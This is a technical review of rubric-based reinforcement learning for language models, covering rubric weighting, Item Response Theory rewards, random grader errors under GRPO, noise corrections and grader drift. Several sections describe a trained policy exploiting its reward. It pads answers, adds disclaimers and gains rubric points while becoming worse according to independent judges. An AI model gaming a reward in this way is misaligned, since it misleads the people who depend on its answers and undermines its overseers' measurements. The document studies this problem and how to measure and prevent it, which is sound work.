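The attorneys may also have applied the rubrics inconsistently, which could explain part of the low correlation. *SoK* (2026), a review of legal grading, notes that the rubric raters agreed with each other only moderately. The intended order came from the prompts given to Claude, and a lawyer might prefer the "best" answers for their presentation. The review also notes that pairwise choices rank answers against each other but give no reasons tied to criteria and no grade that still holds when the other answers change.

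### The same graders with and without the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues made a similar comparison after training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical prompts using their strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B, which matched the reference panel on 92.1% of verdicts. They then compared the trained model's answers with the original model's on 500 prompts.

The three panel models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, judged each pair of answers with and without the prompt's rubric. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% without it. Both methods gave a clear winner on 432 prompts, and on 304 of these the panel preferred the trained policy with the rubric and the original model without it.

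Without the rubric, the models rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities and then overall. The table shows the averages.

| Quality | Original model | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Concision | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

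The trained policy had become better at satisfying the rubric but, according to the three panel models, worse at answering the question. Inconsistent grading is unlikely to explain this, because when the panel models applied the rubrics to the original model's responses, each matched the majority of the other two on 95% to 97% of verdicts. The training grader did make mistakes that the policy could exploit, but the panel's own rubric verdicts also favored the trained policy.

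### What the rubrics reward

Mahmoud and colleagues had a model sort 12,956 criteria from these rubrics by what the grader must check. Criteria that reward a response for including something carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that penalize errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%, and the rest fit neither group. The table shows each category's weight and how often responses satisfied it before and after training.

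| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists particular items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Includes safety advice or a disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Follows a style or format | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Makes no factual errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
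| Avoids something specific | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

Safety advice and disclaimers, which are easy to add to any answer, improved most. Only the category that requires the response to leave something out got worse.

The way models write rubrics helps explain the imbalance. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4.1 to include every element of a perfect response and to phrase each criterion so that "yes" means the response is good. They also warned it against a rubric made up entirely of things to mention. But a rubric writer can list the facts that belong in an answer much more easily than the many ways the answer could be misleading or bloated.

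During training, the average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. For a given prompt, responses that better satisfied the "include something" criteria tended to be longer (correlation 0.53), to make more factual claims (0.44) and, more weakly, to make more incorrect claims (0.20). The share of claims that were wrong was unrelated to how well a response satisfied these criteria (−0.01). This suggests that longer answers contained more errors because they made more claims, and that each claim was about as likely to be wrong as before.

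The link between the imbalance and the drop in quality is correlational, because Mahmoud and colleagues did not train a second policy on rubrics with a different balance. When they repeated the analysis on HealthBench, where criteria that penalize faults carry 22.5% of the weight, overall quality fell by only 0.24. They describe the smaller effect as consistent with HealthBench's more balanced rubrics. However, they tested the same policy, which had never trained on those rubrics, and the judges who rated quality didn't see them. The smaller drop must therefore come from the prompts or from how the policy answered them.

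Two later experiments come closer to testing the cause. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained the same model on the same medical rubrics, but with a different grader. One version of the reward measured only how much of the rubric a response covered. The other also measured the share of its sentences that were both necessary and correct. Coverage was similar, but the win rate against the original model was 10.6% with the first reward and 68.0% with the second. Changing the reward reversed the preference, so the lack of a penalty for unnecessary or incorrect content is at least part of the cause. The experiment doesn't show which of the two mattered more.

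*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested the reward before any training by editing the model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a concrete item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, less than the roughly one-point change from a harmless paraphrase. An answer that lost its key advice but gained a medical term could therefore score well above the original. Recommending an unwarranted, high-risk test had almost no effect (+0.3).

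### How good is the judgment without a rubric?

The judges in Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison had detailed general instructions but no rubric for the specific prompt. Two of the five qualities they rated, concision and relevance, penalize padding. They also had to count false claims and score a response listing many items with several errors below a shorter, accurate one. The trained policy had almost exactly this weakness. A different general prompt might have produced a smaller reversal, although Ryu and colleagues report that their improved policy still beat the original model under other judging prompts.

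People also let their judgment of one quality influence their judgment of another. In *SurveyLens* (2026), experts compared literature surveys by outline, content and references. Their preferences on content matched their preferences on outline 69.4% of the time, but matched their preferences on references only 55.6% of the time. *SurveyLens* concludes that headings and structure partly swayed the experts' judgments of content. Well-organized surveys may also have better content, which would explain some of the pattern.

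*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* shows how much a comparison of answers can depend on the choice of judge. Two judge models, neither of which saw a rubric, compared answers from rubric-trained policies with the untrained model's. The table shows how often each judge preferred the untrained model's answers, averaged over three training runs.

| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
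| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

In science, the two judges reached almost opposite conclusions about the same answers, so a researcher using only one judge could report either a clear success or a clear failure. In writing, both judges strongly preferred the trained policy. Training on a rubric therefore doesn't always make answers worse, and the medical result may not hold in other subjects.

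The evidence is more consistent in medicine. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting with one random seed, so their uncertainty estimates don't cover variation between training runs. The later study found the same reversal in all three of its runs. Physicians wrote its criteria, which makes them a more human standard than a panel's overall opinion, though a model still applied them. When the researchers shortened the trained model's answers by 42%, the score on those criteria did not recover, so length alone doesn't explain the loss.

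### What human outcomes would add

None of these experiments recorded what happened to people who read the answers. The judges agreed that the trained policy's answers were more complete and less concise, but they had to weigh those qualities themselves. To learn how to make that tradeoff in the worried parent's case, researchers could randomly assign parents to read one of the two answers, then ask what they would do next and how soon. A larger trial could record whether the baby saw a doctor that day.

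Random assignment is important because outcomes depend on more than the answer. Yang and colleagues note that a strong legal brief can lose because the facts are bad, so a score that predicts who wins might reflect the facts rather than the quality of the brief. In medicine, severely ill patients may do badly whatever advice they read. Serious harm is also rare, so a trial large enough to detect it would be expensive. Testing whether people understood the advice would be cheaper, and would still show whether they notice a recommendation buried in pages of detail.

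### Weights as a claim about measurement

A rubric can list the right criteria and still combine them badly. In Zhang and colleagues' procedure, the model that writes the criteria also gives each one an importance weight from 1 to 3. The training software then adds up the points, so a criterion with weight 3 counts exactly as much as three criteria with weight 1, whatever else the response contains. Using the total as a measure of quality requires evidence that the criteria contribute to quality in this way.

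Under the original fever rubric, worth 10 points in total, two very different responses can earn the same score.

| Response | Same-day doctor | Warning signs | Avoids medicine first | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the baby to a doctor but suggests medicine first | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Asks about warning signs but never mentions a doctor | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0.5 |

GRPO gives these responses the same advantage, even though only one advises taking the baby to a doctor. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) avoids this by setting the whole reward to zero if a response fails an essential criterion. If advising a doctor's visit were marked as essential, the second response would get a reward of zero.

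Ties also make it harder to distinguish good responses. Zhang and colleagues found that scores from their initial rubrics matched a model judge's preference on 66.2% of pairs from a weaker model but only 40.3% of pairs from a stronger one. This suggests that a rubric becomes less informative as the policy improves. They counted ties as wrong, so the 40.3% figure doesn't mean the rubrics usually preferred the worse response.

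### Rubric Response Theory

Educational testing has a long-established alternative to adding up points. Item response theory treats each question as evidence about a student's ability, and allows some questions to be harder or more revealing than others. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, apply this to rubrics and call their method Rubric Response Theory. Criteria take the place of questions, and the quality of a response takes the place of ability:

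P(criterion satisfied) = Φ(a × (z − b))

Here z is the response's quality, and Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1. The difficulty b is the quality at which a response has an even chance of satisfying the criterion. The discrimination a is how sharply that chance rises with quality. The verdict separates good responses from poor ones well if a is large, but both satisfy the criterion about equally often if a is close to zero. Avoiding a pitfall counts as satisfying a criterion.

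A small network reads the prompt and each criterion and predicts a and b. The grader gives its verdicts as usual. The method then finds the value of z that best explains all the verdicts together, starting from the assumption that most responses are near average, and uses it as the reward for GRPO. After each training step, the network updates its predictions using the new verdicts. The reward does not use the points that the rubric's author assigned.

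An invented example shows how the method breaks ties. Suppose a rubric for advice about a baby's fever has two criteria, each with the same points and a discrimination of 1. One requires the response to advise taking the baby to a doctor, and the other requires it to explain why infections are riskier in young infants. The table gives the estimated quality of responses that satisfy only one criterion.

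| Difficulty of each criterion | Only sends to doctor | Only explains risk |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor moderate (0), explanation hard (2) | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Doctor easy (−2), explanation moderate (0) | −0.4 | −0.6 |

Adding points would produce a tie in both rows. Rubric Response Theory gives surprising verdicts more influence, so meeting a hard criterion helps a response a lot and failing an easy one hurts it a lot. If most responses send the baby to a doctor, the method sensibly penalizes one that doesn't. But if the policy often omits this advice and rarely explains the risk, the response with only the explanation earns more, even though the baby needs a doctor just as much. Difficulty and discrimination describe how a criterion's verdict relates to the other verdicts, not how much the criterion matters to the parent.

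With Qwen3.5-4B as the policy and GPT-5.5 as the grader, the method raised the average share of criteria satisfied across four datasets from 73.4% with ordinary GRPO to 75.1%. With two other policies, the averages were almost the same (59.2% against 59.4%, and 53.8% against 53.7%). Each condition had only one training run, so the 1.7-point gain could partly reflect chance. The method also saved money by grading only the half of the criteria predicted to be most informative, which gave an average within 0.1 points of ordinary GRPO with full grading.

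These scores measure success by the rubric's own criteria, so they can't show that the new reward is more valid. More encouragingly, median responses were shorter than with ordinary GRPO for every policy and dataset. If the method reduces padding, judges without a rubric might prefer its answers, but Yazdani and colleagues don't report a comparison by such judges.

It is also unclear how much the estimated discrimination contributes. In one test, the researchers hid one verdict at a time and predicted it from the others. At distinguishing responses that satisfied a given criterion from those that didn't, the full method and a simple average of the other verdicts both scored 65.8%, where guessing would score 50%. When the test also required ranking criteria by difficulty, the full method scored 79.5% and the average 69.3%, but a version of the method with equal discrimination for every criterion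 scored 79.4%.

### When quality is more than one thing

Rubric Response Theory assumes that every criterion in a rubric measures the same underlying quality, so better responses are more likely to satisfy each one. It also assumes that once a response's quality is known, the verdict on one criterion gives no further information about the verdict on another.

Yazdani and colleagues tested the second assumption using 48 responses per prompt. A single quality accounted for 73% to 85% of the statistical dependence between pairs of criteria. Most of the rest involved criteria with similar wording, which amounts to double counting. But the criteria were only weakly related, with an average correlation between pairs of 0.04 on the medical data and at most 0.12 elsewhere. When the researchers split each rubric in half at random and added up the points, the two halves ranked the same responses quite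 differently, with a Kendall's tau between 0.12 and 0.27. Using their method instead of adding up the points raised tau to between 0.25 and 0.28, so a large part of each ranking still depended on which criteria were in the half.

The assumption of a single quality fails when improving one aspect of a response makes another worse. This seems to have happened in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run, where the policy included more of the required content but satisfied fewer of the criteria about leaving things out. If a rubric has thirty criteria about content and one about brevity, the estimated quality will mostly reflect content, and responses that score higher on it may be less likely to satisfy the brevity criterion. The model can't represent such a criterion properly because it requires discrimination to be at least 0.05. The closest it can come is to treat the brevity verdict as almost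 uninformative, so the reward would nearly ignore the one criterion that discourages padding.

Yazdani and colleagues suggest using several quality scores for rubrics with explicit trade-offs. GRPO still needs a single number for each response, so someone would have to decide how much brevity to give up for more completeness. The verdicts aren't enough to decide this, because they show which criteria tend to be correlated but not what readers need.

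## What random grading errors do to training

Even when a rubric captures quality well, the policy is trained on scores from a grader that makes mistakes. Random errors are the easiest to analyze because their probability depends only on whether the criterion is truly met. For example, a grader might pass 10% of unmet criteria and fail 20% of met ones, whatever else the response contains. No choice of wording makes these errors more likely, so the policy can't learn to cause them. If a grader is too lenient with long answers, its errors are not random in this sense, and the policy can learn to exploit them.

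### Why the signal shrinks by J

Let t be the true verdict on a criterion, 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not, and let g be the grader's verdict. The grader passes an unmet criterion with a probability equal to the false positive rate (FPR). It passes a met criterion with a probability of one minus the false negative rate (FNR). The difference between these probabilities is Youden's J, so one formula covers both cases:

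expected g = FPR + J × t

Suppose a grader wrongly passes 10% of the responses that don't meet a criterion and wrongly fails 20% of those that do. Its average verdict is 0.1 for the first group and 0.8 for the second. The difference, J, is 0.7, compared with 1 for a perfect grader. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so the 0.1 included in every response's expected reward has no effect.

GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which random errors also change. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, show that for a single pass-or-fail reward, the average update shrinks by this factor:

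J × (standard deviation without errors ÷ standard deviation with errors)

In the example, the policy keeps about 70% of the signal on a prompt it gets right half the time, 56% on one it gets right 10% of the time, and 47% on one it gets right 90% of the time. When a group's responses are nearly all right or nearly all wrong, grading errors account for more of the differences between their rewards.

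### When the policy learns and when it unlearns

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, ask whether random errors only slow learning or can also change its outcome. Suppose a share p of the policy's answers to a prompt is wrong. The average advantage of right answers exceeds that of wrong ones by J ÷ σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards with errors included. Training makes answers more likely in proportion to their advantage, which leads to this equation:

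change in p per step = −η × (J ÷ σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

Here η sets the size of the updates. The terms containing p are zero if the policy is always right or always wrong, because the group then has no mix of right and wrong answers to compare. Otherwise every factor except J is positive, so the direction of learning depends only on the sign of J.

If J is positive, wrong answers become rarer until they disappear. If J is zero, the reward gives no direction, so the policy drifts at random. If J is negative, the policy learns to give wrong answers. A J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps needed but leads to the same end point. The equation assumes small updates, averages over many responses, and includes no penalty for moving away from the starting model.

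Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems. Unit tests supplied the true verdicts, and they flipped some of these at random before the verdicts reached the policy. They ran each setting five times for 1,410 steps and measured how many of 594 other problems the policy solved on its first attempt. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of these problems.

| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Solved after training |
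|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of change matches the prediction, but the collapse at J = −0.1 is far larger than the equation implies for a value so close to zero. Rad and colleagues suggest that the training software contributed. It gave no reward to answers that exceeded the length limit, which added false negatives and may have pushed J lower as the policy got worse.

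False positives did more damage than false negatives at the same J of 0.3. This may be because the policy started with low accuracy, so many of its answers were wrong and could be mistakenly marked right. For a prompt that the policy solves 12.8% of the time, with groups of eight as in the experiment, the average push toward right answers keeps about 33% of its strength if all errors are false negatives and 27% if all are false positives. Late in learning, when most answers are right, the equation predicts that false negatives do more damage.

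### Random errors change a rubric's weights

A rubric reward with explicit aggregation is a sum of verdicts, so the formula for one verdict extends to the whole rubric. If every criterion has its own error rates and all the errors are random, then:

expected reward = Σ w × FPR + Σ w × J × t

The first sum is the same for every response to a prompt, so GRPO removes it. Each criterion therefore has an effective weight of w × J, which agrees with Fan and colleagues' result. This weight is derived under the stated assumption, not measured in an experiment.

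Suppose a grader is much more accurate on some of the fever rubric's three criteria than on others. In this example, the third criterion is "avoids suggesting medicine first", with a positive weight.

| Criterion | Weight | J | Effective weight | Intended share | Share after errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-day doctor | 5 | 0.9 | 4.5 | 50% | 73% |
| Warning signs | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 30% | 24% |
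| Avoids medicine first | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 20% | 3% |

The rubric's author wanted the medicine criterion to supply a fifth of the reward, but satisfying it barely raises the policy's average reward. If the J values were reversed, the shares would be 13%, 39% and 47%. A response that only avoided suggesting medicine would then earn more on average than one that only recommended taking the baby to a doctor.

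Random errors can therefore change what a policy learns from a rubric, even if J is positive for every criterion. The prediction that noise affects only the speed of learning applies to a single verdict. With several criteria, the effective weights keep their intended proportions only if J is the same for all of them. When a policy can't satisfy every criterion, for instance because answers must be short, these weights influence which ones it learns to satisfy.

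If a grader had a negative J on one criterion, training would push the policy to violate that criterion while improving on the others. J would be negative if the grader usually reversed the criterion, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did on one response in Han and Kim's test.

A poorly graded criterion also adds randomness to the reward. A J of 0.1 could come from error rates of 45% in both directions. Satisfying the medicine criterion would then raise the average reward by 0.2 points, while random grading errors would give its contribution a standard deviation of about 1 point.

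### Errors in one response and errors across a group

Whether errors occur together affects training, even though it doesn't change the formula for the expected verdict. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, compared four patterns of error on short Python problems. Each problem had three unit tests, and the reward was the share of tests passed, much like a rubric with three equally weighted criteria.

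Training used 374 problems with 16 responses each, and evaluation used 90 other problems with correct verdicts. Every error pattern had a 10% error rate, with new errors drawn each time a problem came up. The table shows each policy's best score, which is the average share of tests passed, minus small penalties for answers without a code block.

| What flips together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
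| No errors | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| Every verdict in the group | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test, for every response | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| Every test, for one response | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| Each verdict separately | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Errors that affected the whole group lowered performance by at most about one and a half points, while errors in individual responses lowered it by three to five. Most patterns had only one or two training runs, so the sizes of these gaps are uncertain.

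GRPO compares responses within groups, which helps explain the difference. If every verdict in a group flips, every advantage changes sign but keeps its size. If this happens with 10% probability, the average advantage is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 times the correct one, so it still ranks the responses correctly. But an error in grading a single response can lift one bad answer above several good ones.

For a rubric grader, the derivation most naturally describes errors that occur separately in each verdict, and these were among the more harmful patterns. Bhattarai and colleagues argue that independent errors partly cancel in the sum, which would predict that they do less harm than errors that flip all three tests of a response together. They did less harm for GLM4 9B but not for Qwen3 8B, so the experiment doesn't settle whether such cancellation helps much in training.

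Plesner and colleagues also raised the error rate for whole groups. Qwen3 8B's score, averaged over two fixed points late in training, stayed within one percentage point of the clean result at error rates up to 20%, and within about two points at 30%. At 20%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The best score fell to 0.817 at an error rate of 40% and 0.599 at 50%.

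At a 50% error rate, J is zero, yet the best score was above the starting score of 0.487. The errors did not affect the penalty for answers without a code block, so the policy could still learn the required format.

### Mathematics results and differences between models

A much larger error rate did little damage in a mathematics experiment. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO and flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, which gives a J of 0.2. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports that the model still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on the MATH-500 test. With clean rewards it reached 75.85%. The errors affected whole questions, the pattern that did less damage in the Python experiment.

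Gains by Qwen models on MATH-500 are weak evidence that a reward is informative. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Shao and colleagues in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. This may be because the model had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could complete the rest of 54.6% of the problems, while Llama3.1-8B could do so for only 3.8%.

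*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) avoids this problem by using newly generated arithmetic. It reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily under correct rewards, showed little or unstable improvement under random ones, and collapsed rapidly under inverted ones. These results match the predictions for positive, zero and negative J.

J doesn't explain why some models break down sooner than others. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards on 30% of questions, even though the resulting J of 0.4 predicts only slower learning. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) links tolerance for bad rewards to how well the model already handles the task. Qwen2.5-7B kept reasonable mathematics scores under uninformative rewards, while Llama-3.1-8B did not improve. Both models improved even with random rewards on two kinds of logic problem that they already handled well.

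El Mansouri and colleagues found that Llama models are not always the fragile ones. The table gives accuracy on the MATH benchmark after training with a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

| Policy | No errors | FPR 10%, FNR 20% | FPR 30%, FNR 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.9% | 39.7% | 34.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.8% | 51.0% | 52.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.2% | 39.5% | 24.9% |

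At the higher error rates, Qwen3-4B lost 27 points, while Llama-3.2-3B lost almost nothing. The same J can therefore do very different amounts of harm depending on the model being trained.

### Why errors can lower the final score

Even if random errors only slow learning, they lower the final score when training ends before the policy catches up, and developers usually stop after a fixed number of steps. In the Python experiment by Rad and colleagues, the policy trained at a J of 0.7 was still 2.2 points behind the clean run after 1,410 steps. They leave open whether it would have caught up with more training.

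Extra training can't always close the gap if the developer also penalizes the policy for moving away from its starting model. This common safeguard is called a KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions. The policy stops changing where the pull of the reward balances the pull of the penalty. Random errors weaken the reward's pull but not the penalty's, so the policy stops closer to its starting model.

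El Mansouri and colleagues prove that this balance point has a lower success rate than the one for clean rewards. Their equation also shows how much this drop depends on the penalty. If the starting model is right 20% of the time, both error rates are 25%, and the penalty strength is 1, clean training settles at a success rate of about 68% and noisy training at about 41%. With a strength of 0.1, both settle above 99.9%. A weak penalty may therefore matter much less than the training budget.

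In Gupta and Joshi's own experiments, which combined a fixed budget with a KL penalty, random errors lowered results by between 0.2 and 30.7 points. They point out that these runs did not limit the size of policy updates in the usual way. In a short test, restoring the limit raised the result with random errors by about 6 points, so part of the drop may come from the setup.

### Correcting for estimated error rates

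If developers know a grader's error rates, they can reverse the formula for the expected verdict. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers*, call this a backward correction:

corrected verdict = (g − FPR) ÷ J

If a grader wrongly passes 10% of unmet criteria and wrongly fails 20% of met ones, the corrected reward is about 1.29 for a pass and −0.14 for a fail. The average reward is then exactly 1 for met criteria and 0 for unmet ones, although individual verdicts can still be wrong.

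GRPO removes any constant shift or rescaling of rewards within a group, so it cancels this correction if the reward is a single verdict. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore also replace the standard deviation of the noisy rewards with an estimate of what it would be without errors.

In a rubric, the correction does change the reward, because criteria with different J values need different rescaling. It restores the intended weights on average but magnifies errors in the worst-graded criteria. In the fever example, the medicine criterion has a weight of 2 and a J of 0.1, so the gap between a pass and a fail grows to 20 points, compared with about 6 for each of the other two criteria. The nearly random verdict on medicine would then often outweigh the rest of the rubric. Fan and colleagues' rescaling had a similar problem.

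Cai and colleagues also propose a forward correction, which adjusts the policy update and needs only the false negative rate. They estimate this rate during training by having a small model recheck about 10% of the answers that a rule-based checker rejects. Gupta and Joshi report that the correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the checker's false negatives depended on formatting. With real checkers, the corrections improved on the uncorrected reward by 1.2 to 2.8 points.

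The correction by El Mansouri and colleagues improved results by up to 6.7 points when real reward models graded mathematics answers. At the highest error rates in the table above, it also raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 24.9% to 31.6%, still far below the 52.2% the model reached without grading errors.

#### What happens if the estimates are wrong

An incorrect estimate of J multiplies the criterion's intended weight by true J ÷ estimated J. This distorts the balance between criteria in a rubric, whereas with a single verdict it only makes the updates too large or too small. If the medicine criterion has a true J of 0.1 and the developer estimates 0.2, its effective weight after correction is 1 instead of the intended 2. If the estimate is 0.05, the effective weight is 4, and a negative estimate would reverse the criterion. An error in the estimated false positive rate that left the estimate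 of J unchanged would do no harm, because it would shift every response's reward equally.

Small values of J are also the hardest to estimate. El Mansouri and colleagues calculate how many examples guarantee an estimate of J within a chosen margin. To get within 20% of the true J with 95% confidence, a developer would need about 880 met and 880 unmet examples if J is 0.5, and about 22,000 of each if J is 0.1. The guarantee is conservative, but even a quarter of these numbers would be impossible to collect for a criterion that belongs to a single prompt.

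Pooling all the criteria to estimate one pair of error rates would leave the criteria's weights as distorted as before, because the correction would rescale every verdict equally and GRPO would cancel the rescaling. Pooling would help only if developers could group criteria with similar error rates and estimate J separately for each group.

The examples used for the estimate must also resemble the policy's real mistakes. El Mansouri and colleagues created wrong answers by changing numbers in correct solutions or adding bugs to working code. A grader may catch these errors more or less easily than the policy's own. The method also assumes that errors are random. Gupta and Joshi describe a test in which wrong reference answers came from the model's own typical mistakes, and the forward correction failed even with the true error rates.

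### How much of this applies to rubrics

Nearly all these experiments used mathematics or programming, where researchers can check answers automatically and control the error rate. The formula for the expected verdict also applies to rubric criteria if the errors are random. The effective weights also require a reward that adds up the verdicts, so they don't apply if the grader gives one overall mark, or if the software clips the total or sets the reward to zero when an essential criterion fails. Under the zero-reward rule, a perfect response would get no reward one time in five if the essential criterion had a 20% false negative rate.

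The tolerance figures, such as 20% of groups or 40% of questions, are much less likely to apply elsewhere because they depend on the model, the training setup and whether errors affect single responses or whole groups.

Gupta and Joshi cite one rubric experiment that fits the theory. Training with negated rubrics reduced a score from 23.4 to 2.9, while training with incomplete rubrics did much less harm. They compare negated rubrics to a negative J and incomplete rubrics to a smaller but still positive one. But they also report that graders with an accuracy of 81% or less pushed a policy below its starting point. If half the answers were right, 81% accuracy would mean a J of 0.62. Random errors at that level should only have slowed learning, so those graders' mistakes were probably not random.

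Real graders tend to repeat their mistakes, as GPT-5 mini did in the *Rubricon* test, and repeated mistakes don't average out over training. The flips in the controlled Python experiments, however, were new each time.

Repeated grading errors don't necessarily harm training. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained some small models on 250 Python problems with unit tests that accepted the same wrong programs every time, and others on the same problems with about a hundred different tests for each. After 400 steps, the average difference between the two groups on new problems was only 0.2 points for the main model, with a statistical upper bound of 0.75. False positives did not become more common during training, which suggests the policy had not learned to produce them.

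## How grading standards and error rates shift over time

The formulas for random errors treat a grader's error rates as constant. Over a long training run, three different changes can alter those rates, and researchers call all three drift.

| What changes | Example | Does a fixed grader version prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| The meaning of a criterion | After reading fifty replies about ibuprofen, the rubric's author decides that advice to see a pharmacist is good enough | No |
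| The grader | The provider updates the model, and the new version passes more borderline replies | Yes |
| The responses | The policy's wrong answers become more coherent, so the same grader catches fewer of them | No |

A grader's standards can change even when its model version is fixed, because someone can edit its prompt. *Who Drifted* (2026), which tries to distinguish changes in a system from changes in its grader, deliberately creates such a case by keeping the grading model and scale the same but adding an instruction to be strict and to choose the lower of two adjacent scores when undecided. Developers therefore need to keep the prompt and sampling settings constant along with the model.

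### Criteria that change as people read responses

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, coined the term "criteria drift". They watched nine industry practitioners build automatic checks for a model that extracted named entities from tweets. The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they also discovered their criteria by grading.

Some participants wanted to add criteria when they met a new kind of bad output, while others reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two participants at first failed any output with an extracted entity that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. One of them also admitted to giving bad grades to outputs that seemed fine, to stay consistent with earlier grades. That habit would raise a reliability score but make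 the grades less valid.

It is hard to say whether such changes are improvements. "Most" may be the more sensible rule, or it may only be a standard low enough for this model to meet. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises the same doubt about its own participants, some of whose earlier concerns faded once they saw concrete outputs. One way to find out would be to show the rule's authors outputs from a different model and ask which version they prefer.

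A pilot before training catches some of this drift, but Shankar and colleagues doubt that grading criteria ever fully settle, because people adapt them to the outputs they see. They compare this to teachers who change a marking scheme halfway through a pile of assignments and then have to regrade the earlier ones. Training keeps producing new kinds of output, so the criteria may keep changing after the pilot.

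### How content analysts keep coders steady

Human coders also start to grade differently over time, even when the rules stay the same. They get tired, develop shortcuts or slowly become more lenient. Sunkavalli (2026) notes in *LLM Judges as Raters* that researchers in educational measurement have documented drift among essay raters for decades.

The simplest way to detect drift in coders' standards is to measure stability by having them recode some texts they coded earlier. A low score shows that a coder's judgments have changed but not which set of codes is better. Research teams can also mix in check items, which are texts whose codes the team has already agreed on, without telling the coders which ones they are. If a coder starts miscoding these, the team reviews the mistakes, retrains the coder and tests again on new texts. When the team changes a rule, it also recodes any earlier material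 that the change could affect.

Agreement between coders is a poor substitute for these checks, because coders who discuss hard cases every week can become more lenient together while their agreement stays high.

The order of the texts matters too. If coders read thirty years of newspapers from oldest to newest and grow more lenient as they go, their leniency will look like a change in the news. Shuffling the texts prevents this. Developers can't shuffle a training run, because later responses don't exist until the policy has learned from earlier ones. But they can save responses from every stage and regrade them all afterwards with one version of the grader.

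### What happens when the grader is updated

Many developers expect a newer model to be a stricter grader. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested this by having old and new versions of three open models score the same machine learning research proposals. The table shows how far scores shifted, measured in standard deviations (SD), and the change in how well each grader separated 12 sound proposals from 12 flawed ones. The last column gives the share of the top 30% of proposals that changed between versions.

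| Update | Shift in average score | Separation of sound and flawed | Top 30% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 SD more lenient | 1.88 to 3.17 | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 SD stricter, possibly chance | 1.00 to 3.92 | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 SD more lenient | 0.73 to 0.24 | 59% |

The newer Qwen model was more lenient and also better at separating good proposals from bad. Some of the turnover in the top 30% would have happened without an update, because the graders ran at a temperature of 0.6, which makes scores vary between runs.

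The new Mistral version gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote specific comments on each one, and the number of defects it listed helped separate sound proposals from flawed ones, but it no longer turned this assessment into a useful score. Rewording the prompt restored some of the variation in scores. The same update caused no such collapse on code reviews, so a developer who tested only on code would have missed the problem.

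Zhang and Yang distinguish three kinds of damage that a new grader version can cause. If all scores move together, the developer can convert old scores to the new scale. If the new version ranks responses differently, the developer needs to rescore the old responses, because no conversion formula can restore the order. If the new version gives nearly every response the same score, it is unusable for that task. In their data, a single conversion formula could correct the average but removed less than 8% of the variation in how individual proposals' scores changed.

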